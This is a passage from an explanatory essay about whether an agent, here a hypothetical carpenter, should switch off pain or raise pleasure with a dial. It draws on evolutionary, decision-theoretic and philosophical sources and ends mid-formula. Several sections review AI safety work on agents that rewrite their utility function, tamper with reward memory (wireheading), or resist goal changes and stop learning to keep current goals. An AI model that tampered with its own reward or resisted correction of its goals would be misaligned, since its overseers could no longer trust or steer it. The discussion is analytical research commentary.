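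The proposal explains why pain can be intense without determining what someone does. A cook holding a very hot pot may put it back on the stove instead of dropping it, because she is confident that a spill would be worse than a burned palm. If holding on turns out to have been a mistake, she will be less confident next time.

Kolodny and colleagues link the actors to parallel circuits that run between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. About 50 such pathways are known in mice. The team predicts that these circuits hold a record of each actor's confidence, separate from reward signals, and that pain depletes this confidence. Until someone looks for that record, the theory remains a plausible design for a brain, with little evidence that real brains follow it.

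The paper also concedes that felt pain does not necessarily work better than wiring the critic directly to the actor at fault. Pain may have appeared by chance and then become hard to replace, just as chicks may be stuck with wasteful begging because the first to stop would get less food. The paper also acknowledges that animals can turn pain down. The body's own cannabis-like chemicals dampen responses to injury in a wide range of species, and an animal that can briefly ignore a wound has more ways to respond to danger. Evolved minds can therefore reduce pain, but they have very little ability to do so through deliberate reasoning.

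### Why satisfaction fades

Minsky noticed the same lack of access in other feelings. Once, when he was falling asleep while working on a technical theory, he imagined that a rival was about to develop the same technique, which made him angry enough to stay awake. The "rival" was a close friend who worked in a different field. Minsky wondered why he needed this trick instead of simply ordering himself not to be sleepy. He answered that "Directness would be too dangerous." If animals could turn off hunger, they might starve, and if they could turn off sleepiness, they would wear out their bodies, so few of them would have left descendants. He concludes that brains evolved to keep deliberate thought away from the systems that keep the body alive, so people can influence those systems only by trickery.

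In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky applied this warning to pleasure. He argued that if people could seize control of their own pleasure systems, they could enjoy the feeling of success without accomplishing anything, and that this would be "the end of everything." A later section considers how far self-stimulation experiments support him.

Ordinary pleasure is also inherently brief. In *Enjoying Discomfort*, another part of his book, Minsky observes that the sweetness of success soon fades as other problems come to mind. He thought this was just as well, since most problems are pieces of larger ones: "Nothing would get done if we succumbed to satisfaction."

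The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explained this fading mathematically in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treat happiness as a measuring instrument with two defects. Its readings have an upper and a lower limit, and a person cannot tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them is too similar. They then ask which instrument with these defects would lead her to the best choices.

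If the carpenter's happiness scale ran from 0 to 100 and had to cover every income from nothing to £1 million, each point would represent £10,000. A job paying £5,000 would feel only 0.3 points better than one paying £2,000, and if she couldn't feel a difference of less than one point, she would be choosing between them at random. If the scale covered only a range of £10,000 around her usual income, each point would represent £100 and the better job would feel 30 points better. The narrow scale helps her choose, but it has to move as her usual income changes. When she gets used to earning more, incomes that once delighted her fall to the middle of the scale or lower.

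In Rayo and Becker's basic model, the best design for happiness is one that jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a benchmark close to the result the person could expect. The benchmark rises with her own past success and with the success of people like her, which would explain why pleasure fades and why people envy their neighbours. This result depends on happiness having a limited range and on people being unable to tell very similar levels of it apart. A mind that stored its feelings as exact numbers could distinguish £2,000 from £5,000 on a scale of any width, so it would not need its satisfaction to fade for this reason.

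Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022) found a second use for dissatisfaction in *The Pursuit of Happiness*. They simulated reinforcement-learning agents in simple grid-like worlds. A standard agent learned only from the reward it found. Others learned from a weighted sum of three things:

felt reward = a × (reward found) + b × (reward found − reward expected) + c × (reward found − reward aspired to)

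The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. The second part makes an agent get used to good results, and the third makes it compare them with a standard. The researchers varied the weights and compared how much actual reward the agents collected.

Agents that used expectations and comparisons learned faster and collected more reward than standard agents in a wide range of worlds, although they were less happy, as measured by felt reward. Comparison helped because it made them explore. An agent that aspires to 10 and finds a place worth 6 registers a shortfall of 4, so it has reason to keep looking, whereas a standard agent may settle there. Expectations were most useful when rewards were scarce or moved around. But the agents did worse when comparisons were too strong or too many options were similar, because they kept searching after they had found something good.

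These are simple programs, and their happiness is a number in an equation. Still, the simulations suggest that dissatisfaction is useful while there is something better to find and the agent doesn't know where it is. An agent that already knew its world well would gain much less from being dissatisfied.

### What the missing switch shows

The lack of a pain switch in evolved minds is only weak evidence that the carpenter should leave her dial alone. The accounts above make it likely that such a switch would have harmed our ancestors. Even that isn't certain, because natural selection can only act on variations that arise, and a switch worked by deliberate thought may never have arisen. If Kolodny and colleagues are right that brains could be stuck with pain by historical accident, its persistence is even weaker evidence that it is the best arrangement.

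A larger gap lies between what helps an animal reproduce and what is good for it. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that natural selection acts only on the outward effects of a mental process. If two designs led to the same behaviour and one hurt far more, selection would not favour the less painful one. Suffering mattered to selection only through its effects on survival and offspring, so years of agony in old age might hardly have mattered. The carpenter has no reason to disregard her own suffering just because it doesn't affect her survival or offspring.

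The carpenter's circumstances also differ from those in which pain evolved. Minsky suggests that people feel no pain from injuries to the brain itself because, before medicine, they could do nothing about them. Chronic pain is the reverse problem, since it continues after doctors have done all they can. He compares it to a "programming bug", a clash between an ancient alarm and the more recent ability to make long-term plans. Weeks of interrupted thought did little harm to an animal with few plans. Medicine also changes the smoke detector calculation. If an X-ray shows that the carpenter's thumb isn't broken, the chance that her next twinge means serious damage may fall from one in 50 to one in 5,000. She would then lose 50,000 points by obeying 5,000 such twinges, all to prevent one injury that would lose her 1,000.

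People already pursue aims other than passing on their genes. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this came about. No animal can measure its own fitness, which depends on facts such as the make-up of the next generation. Feelings provide a rough estimate, so hunger feels bad and sugar tastes good. Animals then began to use feelings to compare options, as rats do when they put up with cold to reach tastier food. Eventually the feelings became goals in themselves. People run ultramarathons and binge-watch television because they enjoy it, even when doing so doesn't improve their chances of having children, or reduces them.

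This argument rests on evolutionary theory and everyday examples, and other explanations of ultramarathons are possible. If it is broadly right, the carpenter makes no mistake when she cares about how she feels rather than how many descendants she has. But feelings drifted away from the body's needs even though people had to do something to get the feelings they wanted, such as bake a cake and eat it. With a dial, she could get those feelings without doing anything, and her feelings could lose whatever connection with her health they still have.

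So the absence of a switch in evolved minds doesn't show that a better-informed agent should refuse one. The stronger reason for caution is Gwern's point about mistakes, which applies to any agent that uses the same faulty judgement to plan its day and to control its pain. Better information helps the carpenter only if it comes from a source independent of her wish to finish the table, such as an X-ray or a doctor's opinion. A patient under general anaesthetic already gives up her pain with similar safeguards, since the anaesthetist watches over her body while she cannot, and the pain can return afterwards without her having to choose it.

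## Whether switching off pain is the rational choice

Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, the carpenter has to decide about a whole working year, with nobody watching over her. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple procedure. For each option, she multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the lowest total, called the expected loss. The numbers below are invented, so they illustrate the method but aren't a basis for any real person's decision.

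### One year of burns

The carpenter bends wood with steam and burns herself ten times a year. Each burn causes her 2 units of pain. The pain makes her treat every burn promptly, so none gets worse, and her total for the year is 10 × 2 = 20 units of pain.

If she switched off pain for the year, she would neglect 10 burns, each with a 5 per cent risk of an injury that does 100 units of harm. Her expected harm would be 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 50 units, so she is better off keeping her pain.

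Now suppose she can buy a wristband that flashes when something burns her. She responds to the flash nine times in ten, which leaves one neglected burn a year and an expected loss of 1 × 0.05 × 100 = 5. The wristband is therefore a better choice than either feeling pain or having no warning at all.

She could also feel the pain, examine the damage and then turn the dial down, as she did with her thumb. Suppose this cuts the pain of each burn to 0.2 units but leaves a 0.5 per cent risk of serious injury, because she sometimes misjudges what she sees. The expected harm for the year is then 10 × (0.2 + 0.005 × 100) = 7 units.

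| Option | Pain | Expected injury | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pain | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| No pain and no alarm | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Painless alarm, heeded nine times in ten | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pain switched off after she examines the burn | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Pain is better than no warning at all when the risk it removes, multiplied by the harm of the injury, is greater than the pain itself. Here the expected harm it prevents is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the pain is 2, so pain is worth keeping. If the risk per burn fell below 2 per cent, she would be better off without pain, even with no alarm to replace it. The wristband is better than pain only if she heeds it more than six times in ten. Brand's patients ignored painless alarms, so they might not have heeded it that often.

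These comparisons assume that she estimates the risk correctly, which her wish to keep working may prevent.

Chronic pain is an easier case. Suppose her back has ached for years after an old injury healed, leaving her 1 unit worse off each day, and she learns nothing useful from the ache. Switching it off gains her 365 units a year and adds no risk. Even if her dial could only switch off all pain at once, she would gain 385 units and expect to lose 50.

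These sums include the unpleasantness of pain as something bad in itself. In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) argues against philosophers who hold that it is bad only because of its effects, such as lost sleep or spoiled work. If they were right, an hour of agony with no further effects would give the carpenter no reason to take a painkiller. Bain thinks that an unpleasant pain is an experience of the body as being in a bad state. Critics object that taking a painkiller would then make no more sense than shooting a messenger, since it removes the experience but leaves the damage. Bain argues that his view can still explain why the experience is bad in itself.

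She rates a serious injury as high as 100 because she wants to go on making furniture. Suppose that a year without pain would also weaken her interest in her trade, so that by December she would rate the same injury at 10. The expected loss from the painless year would then be 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5 by her December standard, which is better than 20, but 50 by her present standard. Both calculations are correct, so she needs some way to decide which standard to use.

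### Judging by present or future values

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied this choice mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They asked whether a highly intelligent machine that could rewrite its own goals would replace them with trivially easy ones.

At each step, their agent acts on the world, observes the result, and chooses the *utility function* it will have at the next step. A utility function is a rule that scores what has happened, here from 0 to 1. To stay the same, the agent chooses the function it already has. It also has a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, which changes when its utility function changes. The agent takes future steps into account, but a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less.

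Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for such an agent to work out what an action is worth. For a decision at step 1, their formulas come to this:

Hedonistic: E_same[ u₂(h₁) + γ × u₃(h₂) + γ² × u₄(h₃) + … ]

Ignorant: E_same[ u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + … ]

Realistic: E_changed[ u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + … ]

In these formulas, h₁ is everything that has happened by the end of step 1, h₂ by the end of step 2, and so on. u₁ is the agent's present utility function, and u₂, u₃ and u₄ are its later ones. E is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. E_same is calculated as if the agent will keep its present policy, and E_changed with whatever policy it will actually have later.

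The *hedonistic agent* scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The *ignorant agent* uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that modifying itself will change how it acts later. The *realistic agent* also uses its current utility function, but it does foresee this change.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and for winning. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

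We can add numbers to the example. Let γ be 0.9, so that a constant score per step adds up to ten times that score. Suppose the agent averages 0.6 per step when it plays to win. After the edit, every move would seem equally good to it, so it would play carelessly and average 0.1 by its old standard.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
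| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses the edit |

The hedonistic agent gives the edit a value of 10 because it expects to score every future step at 1. The ignorant agent uses its old standard and wrongly expects to go on playing well, so it values editing and not editing equally. The realistic agent expects one more good move, worth 0.6, and then careless play worth 0.9 after discounting.

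Everitt and colleagues proved that for a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, since no policy can have a higher value. Such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, or it might not mind being switched off. They also proved that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whichever edit comes with it, so it may change itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that do equally well by its original utility function, though it may still rewrite its code to run faster.

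The third result strengthens an earlier one by Bill Hibbard, who showed that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that all of the agent's optimal policies are safe in this sense, even when it breaks ties at random.

These proofs need strong assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly and know exactly what each edit would do to it. Its utility function and its predictions about the world must not depend on the edits. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent reaches by following its own choices. The next section describes what can happen when an agent is imperfect.

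The assumption about edits matters most for the carpenter, because it leaves out her main reason for using the dial, which is to stop hurting. In the model, an edit can matter to a realistic agent only if it changes what the agent later does. Turning the pain dial therefore fits better as an action on the world that changes what she perceives. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't restrict such actions. The realistic chess agent would refuse to rewrite its utility function, but it might well tamper with the chess program to get rewards for games it had lost.

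A realistic agent can therefore still wirehead if it values reward. The paper's "hedonistic" agent also differs from the philosophical hedonist of the first section. The paper's agent judges by whatever values it will have later, which could be about anything, while the philosophical hedonist currently values pleasure and can judge strictly by that present value.

### Whether reason requires an agent to keep its goals

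The theorem about realistic agents doesn't show that a rational agent has to judge by its present values. Many writers on AI believe a rational agent does have to, because keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the standard example of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. If the machine came to want as few as possible, the world would probably contain fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

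Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They accept that keeping a goal makes success more likely, but deny that abandoning one is irrational. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has.

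The critic, writing in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one. The paper's answer is that rationality doesn't forbid people to make choices that will cause them to fail at a goal, if they will no longer have that goal when they fail.

The dispute depends on what Marian's goal is about. If she wants the wall to be blue, she can see on the first day that her choice leads to an unfinished wall, and losing the desire won't finish it. If she only wants to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time, she loses nothing. Another commenter pointed out that an agent of the second kind would want to give itself very easy goals immediately, much like the hedonistic agent. A co-author replied that the paper claims only that changing goals wouldn't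 be irrational, not that agents will do it.

The carpenter can accept that narrow claim and still judge by her present values. If she cares about good furniture, a future in which she happily makes bad furniture looks worse to her now, whatever she will think of it later. That concern itself gives her a reason to protect it. She may also have a second reason, because the same author notes that an agent with well-being can make a mistake about its own good by dropping a goal that was making its life better.

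### When changing a feeling changes a value

Judging by present values would be easy if the dials changed only her feelings, which is often all they would change. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a sprained wrist still wants the wrist to heal, and the carpenter who turned her thumb pain down to 1 still wanted to use her thumb. But feelings also help form and sustain values, and may be part of what values are, so changing her feelings could also change her values.

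In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might behave, distinguishes learning that changes beliefs from learning in which feelings change desires. If someone tells him that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, his beliefs change but not his desires. If he tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, he gains a desire to do it again. This second kind of learning also removes desires, as when people with depression stop wanting to do things that have become unpleasant.

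If that is right, an apprentice who never felt a burn might never come to dislike touching hot metal. The carpenter already dislikes it, but her dislike may fade if touching hot metal no longer feels bad. She might find a year later that she has lost several desires, even though she edited none of them directly.

A stronger claim is that values consist partly of feelings. *Valence and Value* (2017), by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, argues that valence is a central component of pains, pleasures, moods and feelings of desire, and seems to help motivate every kind of intentional action. Byrnes goes further in *Valence & Normativity*, calling valence "the very substance out of which all normativity is built". If the thought of getting up has positive valence, it stays in his mind and he probably gets up, but if the valence is negative, another thought replaces it. The same plan can have either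 valence, depending on how one thinks of it. Going to the gym may be attractive as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and unattractive as a visit to somewhere loud, cold and smelly.

On this picture, the carpenter rejects the thought of delivering a table with a bad joint because it has negative valence for her. If a dial for shame removed that valence, it would remove part of her standards. She would still believe the joint was bad, but the belief might no longer stop her from delivering the table.

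However, Byrnes uses "valence" differently from most psychologists. In the introduction to the same series, he explains that he means something closer to motivation than to how good or bad an experience feels. These can differ, since people sometimes crave things they no longer enjoy. A dial that changed only how good or bad experiences feel might therefore leave the carpenter's motives in place, at least until the new feelings changed them through learning. Whether any real dial could do that depends on how brains work, and the patients described earlier don't settle it.

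Before each adjustment, the carpenter can ask what she would do differently a year later. If she would sleep better and make the same furniture, the adjustment would change a feeling. It would change a value if she would stop checking her joints, and she would count that as a loss by her present values.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

What an agent would lose by wireheading depends on what it finds rewarding. Tomasik (2014) distinguishes raw rewards, which depend directly on sensory input, from rewards that depend on beliefs about the world. The taste of sugar is close to a raw reward. An animal's relief at escaping a predator depends on a belief, because it comes when the animal concludes that it is safe, even if nothing it senses has changed.

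An agent that pursues raw rewards may wirehead by accident. Tomasik imagines a robot that seeks light and ends up pressed against a light bulb forever. The robot has no idea what light was supposed to lead to, so it hasn't decided to cheat. Rewards that depend on beliefs are harder to fake, because people can't make themselves believe things by willpower. For example, an animal running from a predator can't easily convince itself that it is relaxing on a beach.

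If the carpenter could control her feelings directly, she would lose that protection, because she could feel satisfied without believing anything false. She would then need a reason not to make herself feel satisfied.

Tomasik argues that a person's own happiness is only part of what she wants. He writes her utility as a sum that gives her own happiness a weight of 1, each child's happiness a weight of 0.5, and the happiness of other relatives and friends weights of their own. People may also value things that aren't anyone's happiness, such as knowledge or justice. He then adapts Nozick's experience machine so that it makes its user believe that she, her family and the whole world are perfectly happy. The machine would make her happy but do nothing for the rest of the sum, since she would no longer be there to look after her children.

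Suppose the carpenter and her two children each have a happiness of 60, and she gives each child's happiness half the weight of her own. Her utility is 60 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 120. In the machine, her own happiness would rise to 100, but her neglected children would fall to 10 each, so her utility would be 100 + 5 + 5 = 110, and she declines to enter. Once inside, she would believe that the children were at 100 too and would calculate her utility as 200, but she decides beforehand, with true beliefs.

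This reason has a limit. She loses 50 points through her children, so she would enter a machine that raised her own happiness by more than 50. If bliss could be a thousand times better than anything people now feel, her own happiness would outweigh all the other terms in the formula, and an agent that added up its values this way would choose bliss. To avoid that, it would have to cap the value of its own pleasure, or treat its children's welfare as something no amount of pleasure could outweigh.

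Tomasik also considers machines that could rewrite the code that reports their reward. He suggests, roughly, that such a machine will wirehead if it evaluates an action after taking it, but not if it evaluates the action beforehand with its original beliefs and utility function. This resembles the contrast between the hedonistic and realistic agents. He calls the whole argument speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded, so the behaviour may be more common than his reasoning suggests. An agent may also fail to notice that an edit would corrupt its goals.

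### Knowing about a reward without wanting it

Byrnes offers a different explanation of why an agent that understands wireheading might still decline it. An agent can know that something would be rewarding without wanting it. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a thread on the forum of the brain-research company Numenta, he imagines a brain-like AI whose designers reward it in proportion to the money it earns. The computer stores the reward as a number at a memory address. Two theories fit all the AI's experience equally well. One is that it gets a reward when it earns money, and the other is that it gets a reward when the number at that address is high. The AI should tamper with the number if it accepts the second theory but not if it accepts the first.

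Byrnes expects the AI to go by the first theory, for the following reasons.

1. The AI learns what money is early on, and earning it reliably comes before a reward, so it comes to want money.
2. Its desires change only when a reward is larger or smaller than it predicted.
3. Later it learns about the memory address. But it already predicts its rewards correctly from the money, so nothing makes it want a high number at that address.
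4. It would start to want the high number if it once tampered with the address and got a huge, unexpected reward.
5. To do that, it would first have to choose to tamper, and at present it wants money. It may foresee that tampering would make it stop earning.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a "Finders Keepers" pattern, in which the first desire that predicts a reward well tends to keep its place. Children learn that eating sweets is rewarding long before they learn about the brain signals involved, and most go on wanting sweets rather than the signals. He concludes that nearly everyone wants pleasure when other things are equal, but almost nobody wants only pleasure.

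The order of experiences therefore matters. Byrnes thinks that people with families would be horrified to neglect them for electrical stimulation, while people addicted to the stimulation might be just as horrified to give it up for a family. So he expects an AI that could reach its own reward from the start to try it immediately and do little else. An AI that gets access only after developing other goals might refuse.

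An agent with foresight can also avoid experiences because they would change what it wants. Byrnes has never smoked, since he doesn't want to become addicted. He also imagines a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug or a meditation course that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed, and he would abandon it if he were content.

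Byrnes thinks this is a strong default with exceptions, since people resist some changes to their desires and welcome others. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Many people are glad that their desires have changed with age, though he concedes that they may be making the best of something they couldn't prevent.

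Other members of the Numenta forum disagreed with Byrnes. One thought that any sufficiently intelligent agent with access to its own source code would very likely wirehead, and suggested that Byrnes was reluctant to turn up his own pleasure because of social training, which an AI might lack. Byrnes replied that he had no idea how likely wireheading was. His argument shows how an agent could avoid it without special protection, but he admits that a mistake, curiosity or a random memory fault could lead the AI to experience the reward for the first time.

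Byrnes's argument also gives less reason to expect the carpenter to resist switching off pain than to resist seeking extreme pleasure. She has never had a pleasure dial at 100, so on his account she knows it would feel wonderful but doesn't crave it. She has felt pain stop many times, after ice, rest or a tablet, and already wants that relief. When she first turns her pain dial from 85 to 1, the relief will be faster and more complete than she has learned to expect. In his account, that kind of surprise creates a new desire, so even a sensible first use of the dial may make her want to use it again.

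### How the answer depends on the agent

A pure hedonist, who values only her own hedonic tone, loses less from an injury if she has the dial. Suppose 70 of the 100 units are pain and misery, which she could also switch off, and the other 30 are pleasure she would miss by dying sooner. Her expected loss from a year without pain is then 10 × 0.05 × 30 = 15, which is less than the 20 units of ordinary pain. So she should switch off her pain even if she has no alarm, though the wristband would cut the loss to 1.5. She also has reason to turn her pleasure up as far as she can without endangering herself, a trade-off that Argonov's formula for lifetime pleasure, in the next section, makes precise. Judging by her present values doesn't restrain her, because she already values bliss.

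An agent with goals in the world should switch off a pain when, by its present values, the relief is worth more than any protection it loses. This is nearly always true of chronic pain that carries no information, and removing such pain may also help the agent's other goals. A carpenter whose back doesn't ache, for instance, can work longer. She should also switch off a sharp pain once she has examined the injury, or once she has another alarm that she will heed. She will normally refuse an adjustment if she foresees that it would weaken her goals, because she counts that as a loss. But she might accept it if it served those goals better on the whole. For example, she might dull her pride in her work a little if it were making her too anxious to finish anything.

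An agent that is unsure what it values has more reason to choose changes it can reverse. Suppose the carpenter thinks hedonism might be true. If it is, permanent bliss would be worth 100 to her and reversible pain relief 60. If furniture and friends matter too, permanent bliss would be worth 0 and reversible relief 70. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, bliss has an expected value of 50 and relief 65. She should choose permanent bliss only if she is more than about 64 per cent confident in hedonism, and the threshold would be higher if we counted the chance to change her mind later. The calculation works only if she can measure both kinds of value on one scale, which is doubtful.

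The carpenter's uncertainty about her values also makes it harder for her to judge by the ones she has now. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because any later function looks worse by its present one. The carpenter would make the same mistake if she treated her best guess about her values as final and adjusted her feelings to fit it. She can avoid this if she now wants to live by the values she would hold after learning more. She would then have a reason to leave some unpleasant feelings alone. If she feels flat after a month of easy contentment, that may be her best evidence that contentment isn't all she wants, and she would lose that evidence if she used the dial to remove the flatness.

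## How small changes could add up to permanent bliss

Suppose the carpenter uses the dial to remove the flatness. She feels better, and she has one less reason to refuse the next adjustment. Each adjustment also partly shapes the person who decides on the next. Sotala describes this slide in *Technology will destroy human nature*, where one small adjustment after a bad day makes permanent bliss look less strange and so leads to another adjustment.

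Sotala's account relies partly on the carpenter always being able to raise her usual mood. Even if the chance that she does so is only 1 in 1,000 on any given day, she will do it about 11 times in 30 years. Her changes also tend to be upward, since a bad day gives her a reason to raise her mood and she has no reason to lower it on a good one.

Sotala also assumes that each edit weakens her reluctance to make another. But each edit also removes some of the bad days that prompt edits. If each one halved her bad days without changing her reluctance, she would wait twice as long before the second edit and four times as long before the third, and she might never get near bliss. The edits would come faster only if her reluctance fell faster than the number of bad days. Even without bad days, she might keep making edits because she envied a neighbour who is never unhappy. He offers no evidence about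 these rates, and probably nobody has any.

### "Crash Space" and the loss of restraint

R. Scott Bakker's story *Crash Space* (2015), published in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, brings together a few people with experimental modifications to their minds and someone who has none. Bakker says it is about autonomy, and whether people can still feel that they govern themselves once they have technical mastery over their own brains.

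Eric Schwitzgebel drew a different mechanism from the story. Guilt can restrain people only if they can't turn it off at will. Once someone has turned it down a little, they have less guilt to stop them from turning it down further. The same is true of concern for the future.

Suppose the carpenter has promised a table for Friday but wants to go fishing on Thursday. On Wednesday night she lowers her guilt from 60 to 50, just to get some sleep. At 50, delivering a day late seems forgivable, so she goes fishing and lowers it to 30 to enjoy the river. At 30, the customer's phone call is only a nuisance, so she sets her guilt to 5, a setting that would have appalled her on Wednesday, and turns down her concern for next month as well.

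In Sotala's version, bliss has to become more attractive. Here the restraint can disappear while bliss stays as attractive as before, so a single reckless evening might be enough. She could also move in the other direction. If she turned her guilt up, she might feel guilty about wanting to turn it down again, and keep raising it to 100. A slide towards comfort is more likely only because each step down brings relief and each step up hurts. She also has restraints other than guilt. With her guilt at 30, she may still want the customer's next order, and her family may object to the fishing.

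Bakker himself makes a much broader claim. He argues that people understand themselves and one another with rules of thumb that evolved in brains unable to observe their own workings. These rules work because the things they rely on stay the same. In *crash space*, a short essay posted online with the story, Bakker (2017) uses the title phrase for situations where the rules seem to fit a problem but no longer solve it. People create such situations here and there when they change their surroundings (his example is irrational fears), but when they change their brains, they alter their relation to every situation at once. He thinks even a widespread ability to wipe painful memories might be ruinous, though he adds, "Who knows?"

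Bakker calls one form of this the Augmentation Paradox in *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism* (2015). He argues that improving one inherited mental capacity degrades every other capacity that depends on its old form. For example, the carpenter's apprentice may learn how serious a mistake is by watching her face. If she turns down her irritation, she has a calmer day, but he can no longer tell from her face whether he has ruined a board or just left a rough edge. In a comment reproduced in *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* (2015), Bakker says the paradox matters most in social life.

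The philosopher Allen Buchanan had already given reasons to doubt this kind of argument. In an interview discussed in The New Atlantis, he said that opponents of enhancement imagine a human being as the work of a master engineer, so delicately balanced that any attempt to improve it is bound to end in disaster. He replied that people are "cobbled together" from crude solutions to short-term problems. Another passage of the interview, in RealClearMarkets' *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), describes literacy and numeracy as earlier improvements people made to their own capacities. Powell and Buchanan (2011) add in *Breaking Evolution's Chains* that unguided evolution works under constraints that severely limit how far it can produce what people value, and that deliberate genetic modification could remove those constraints.

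Bakker would accept much of this, since he also describes human beings as a bundle of fixes to ancestral problems. But he concludes that each fix may fail when those around it change, whereas Buchanan concludes that there is no perfect balance to upset. They disagree about how much the parts depend on one another, and the answer probably varies from part to part. The New Atlantis replies to Buchanan that new traits often arise from small mutations that change how old and very stable genes interact, so a person is partly a patchwork and partly a balanced whole. Powell and Buchanan also see some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature, and call for cautious rules of thumb to guide modification.

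Literacy is a good counterexample to the claim that every improvement to the mind is dangerous. It is weaker against Schwitzgebel's point about guilt, because people who learned to read kept the feelings that would have helped them notice if reading was harming them, while a dial for guilt changes one of those feelings. Buchanan's examples give the carpenter reason to expect that many changes to her mind would be safe, but none of them involves a change to whatever would make her stop.

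### Ten small edits

A constructed example with invented numbers shows how a series of approved edits can end somewhere the agent would have refused to go. The carpenter cares about her projects, meaning her furniture, friends and family, and about pleasure. She gives her projects a weight, w, of 0.8 and pleasure the remaining 0.2. An edit is worth

(1 − w) × (pleasure gained) − w × (loss to her projects)

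Each edit adds 1 unit of pleasure. The first takes 0.2 units away from her projects, the second 0.3, the third 0.4, and so on up to 1.1 for the tenth. Each edit also multiplies w by 0.8, so she cares a little less about her projects.

| Edit | Weight on projects beforehand | Loss to projects | Value by her current weights | Value by her original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
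| 2 | 0.64 | 0.3 | +0.17 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.6 | +0.48 | −0.28 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.8 | +0.62 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | +0.77 | −0.68 |

All ten edits pass when she judges each one by the weights she has at that moment. By her original weights, only the first passes, and the ten together score −3.2, because she gains 10 units of pleasure at a weight of 0.2 and loses 6.5 units from her projects at a weight of 0.8. She also rates the edits more highly as they do more damage. The first barely passes, and the tenth, which harms her projects most, gets her highest score.

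The outcome is very sensitive to how fast her values drift. If each edit cut the weight on her projects by 5 per cent instead of 20, she would make two edits and refuse the third. At 6 per cent she would make all ten. So the third premise of the argument in the first section, that each removal makes the next adjustment easier to accept, could be true of both versions of the carpenter, but only one ends up near bliss. She would have trouble telling by introspection whether her values were drifting by 5 per cent or 6 per cent with each edit.

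Suppose she realises before she starts that her later selves will judge each edit separately, as in the table. She is then choosing between no edits, worth 0, and all ten, worth −3.2. Unless she can bind herself to stop after the first edit (a later section discusses ways to do this), she refuses even that one and gives up its small benefit of 0.04.

She might instead expect to keep looking ahead after each edit. After the first, with w at 0.64, she would see that a second edit leads to the other eight. By her weights then, those nine edits together are worth −0.79, so she would stop. Knowing this, she can safely make the first edit and keep the 0.04. But if she made the second edit on impulse, w would fall to 0.51 and the remaining eight would be worth +0.83 to her, so she would knowingly make them all. Looking ahead protects her only if she does it before her values have changed too much,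 and in Schwitzgebel's version of the slide, concern for the future is among the first things she turns down.

### Small mistakes that grow

An agent that looks far ahead can still go wrong if it chooses slightly badly. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that, in their model, self-modification does not harm a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model with an imperfect agent. At each step, the agent acts on the world and picks the policy it will follow at the next step. It gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, its whole future is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

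The team calls an agent an *ε-optimizer* if its choice is worth at most ε (epsilon, a small number) less than the best one available. They asked how much worse the agent's policy might have become by step t, compared with the policy it started with, and proved this limit:

average loss at step t ≤ the smaller of ε ÷ γ^(t−1) and 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

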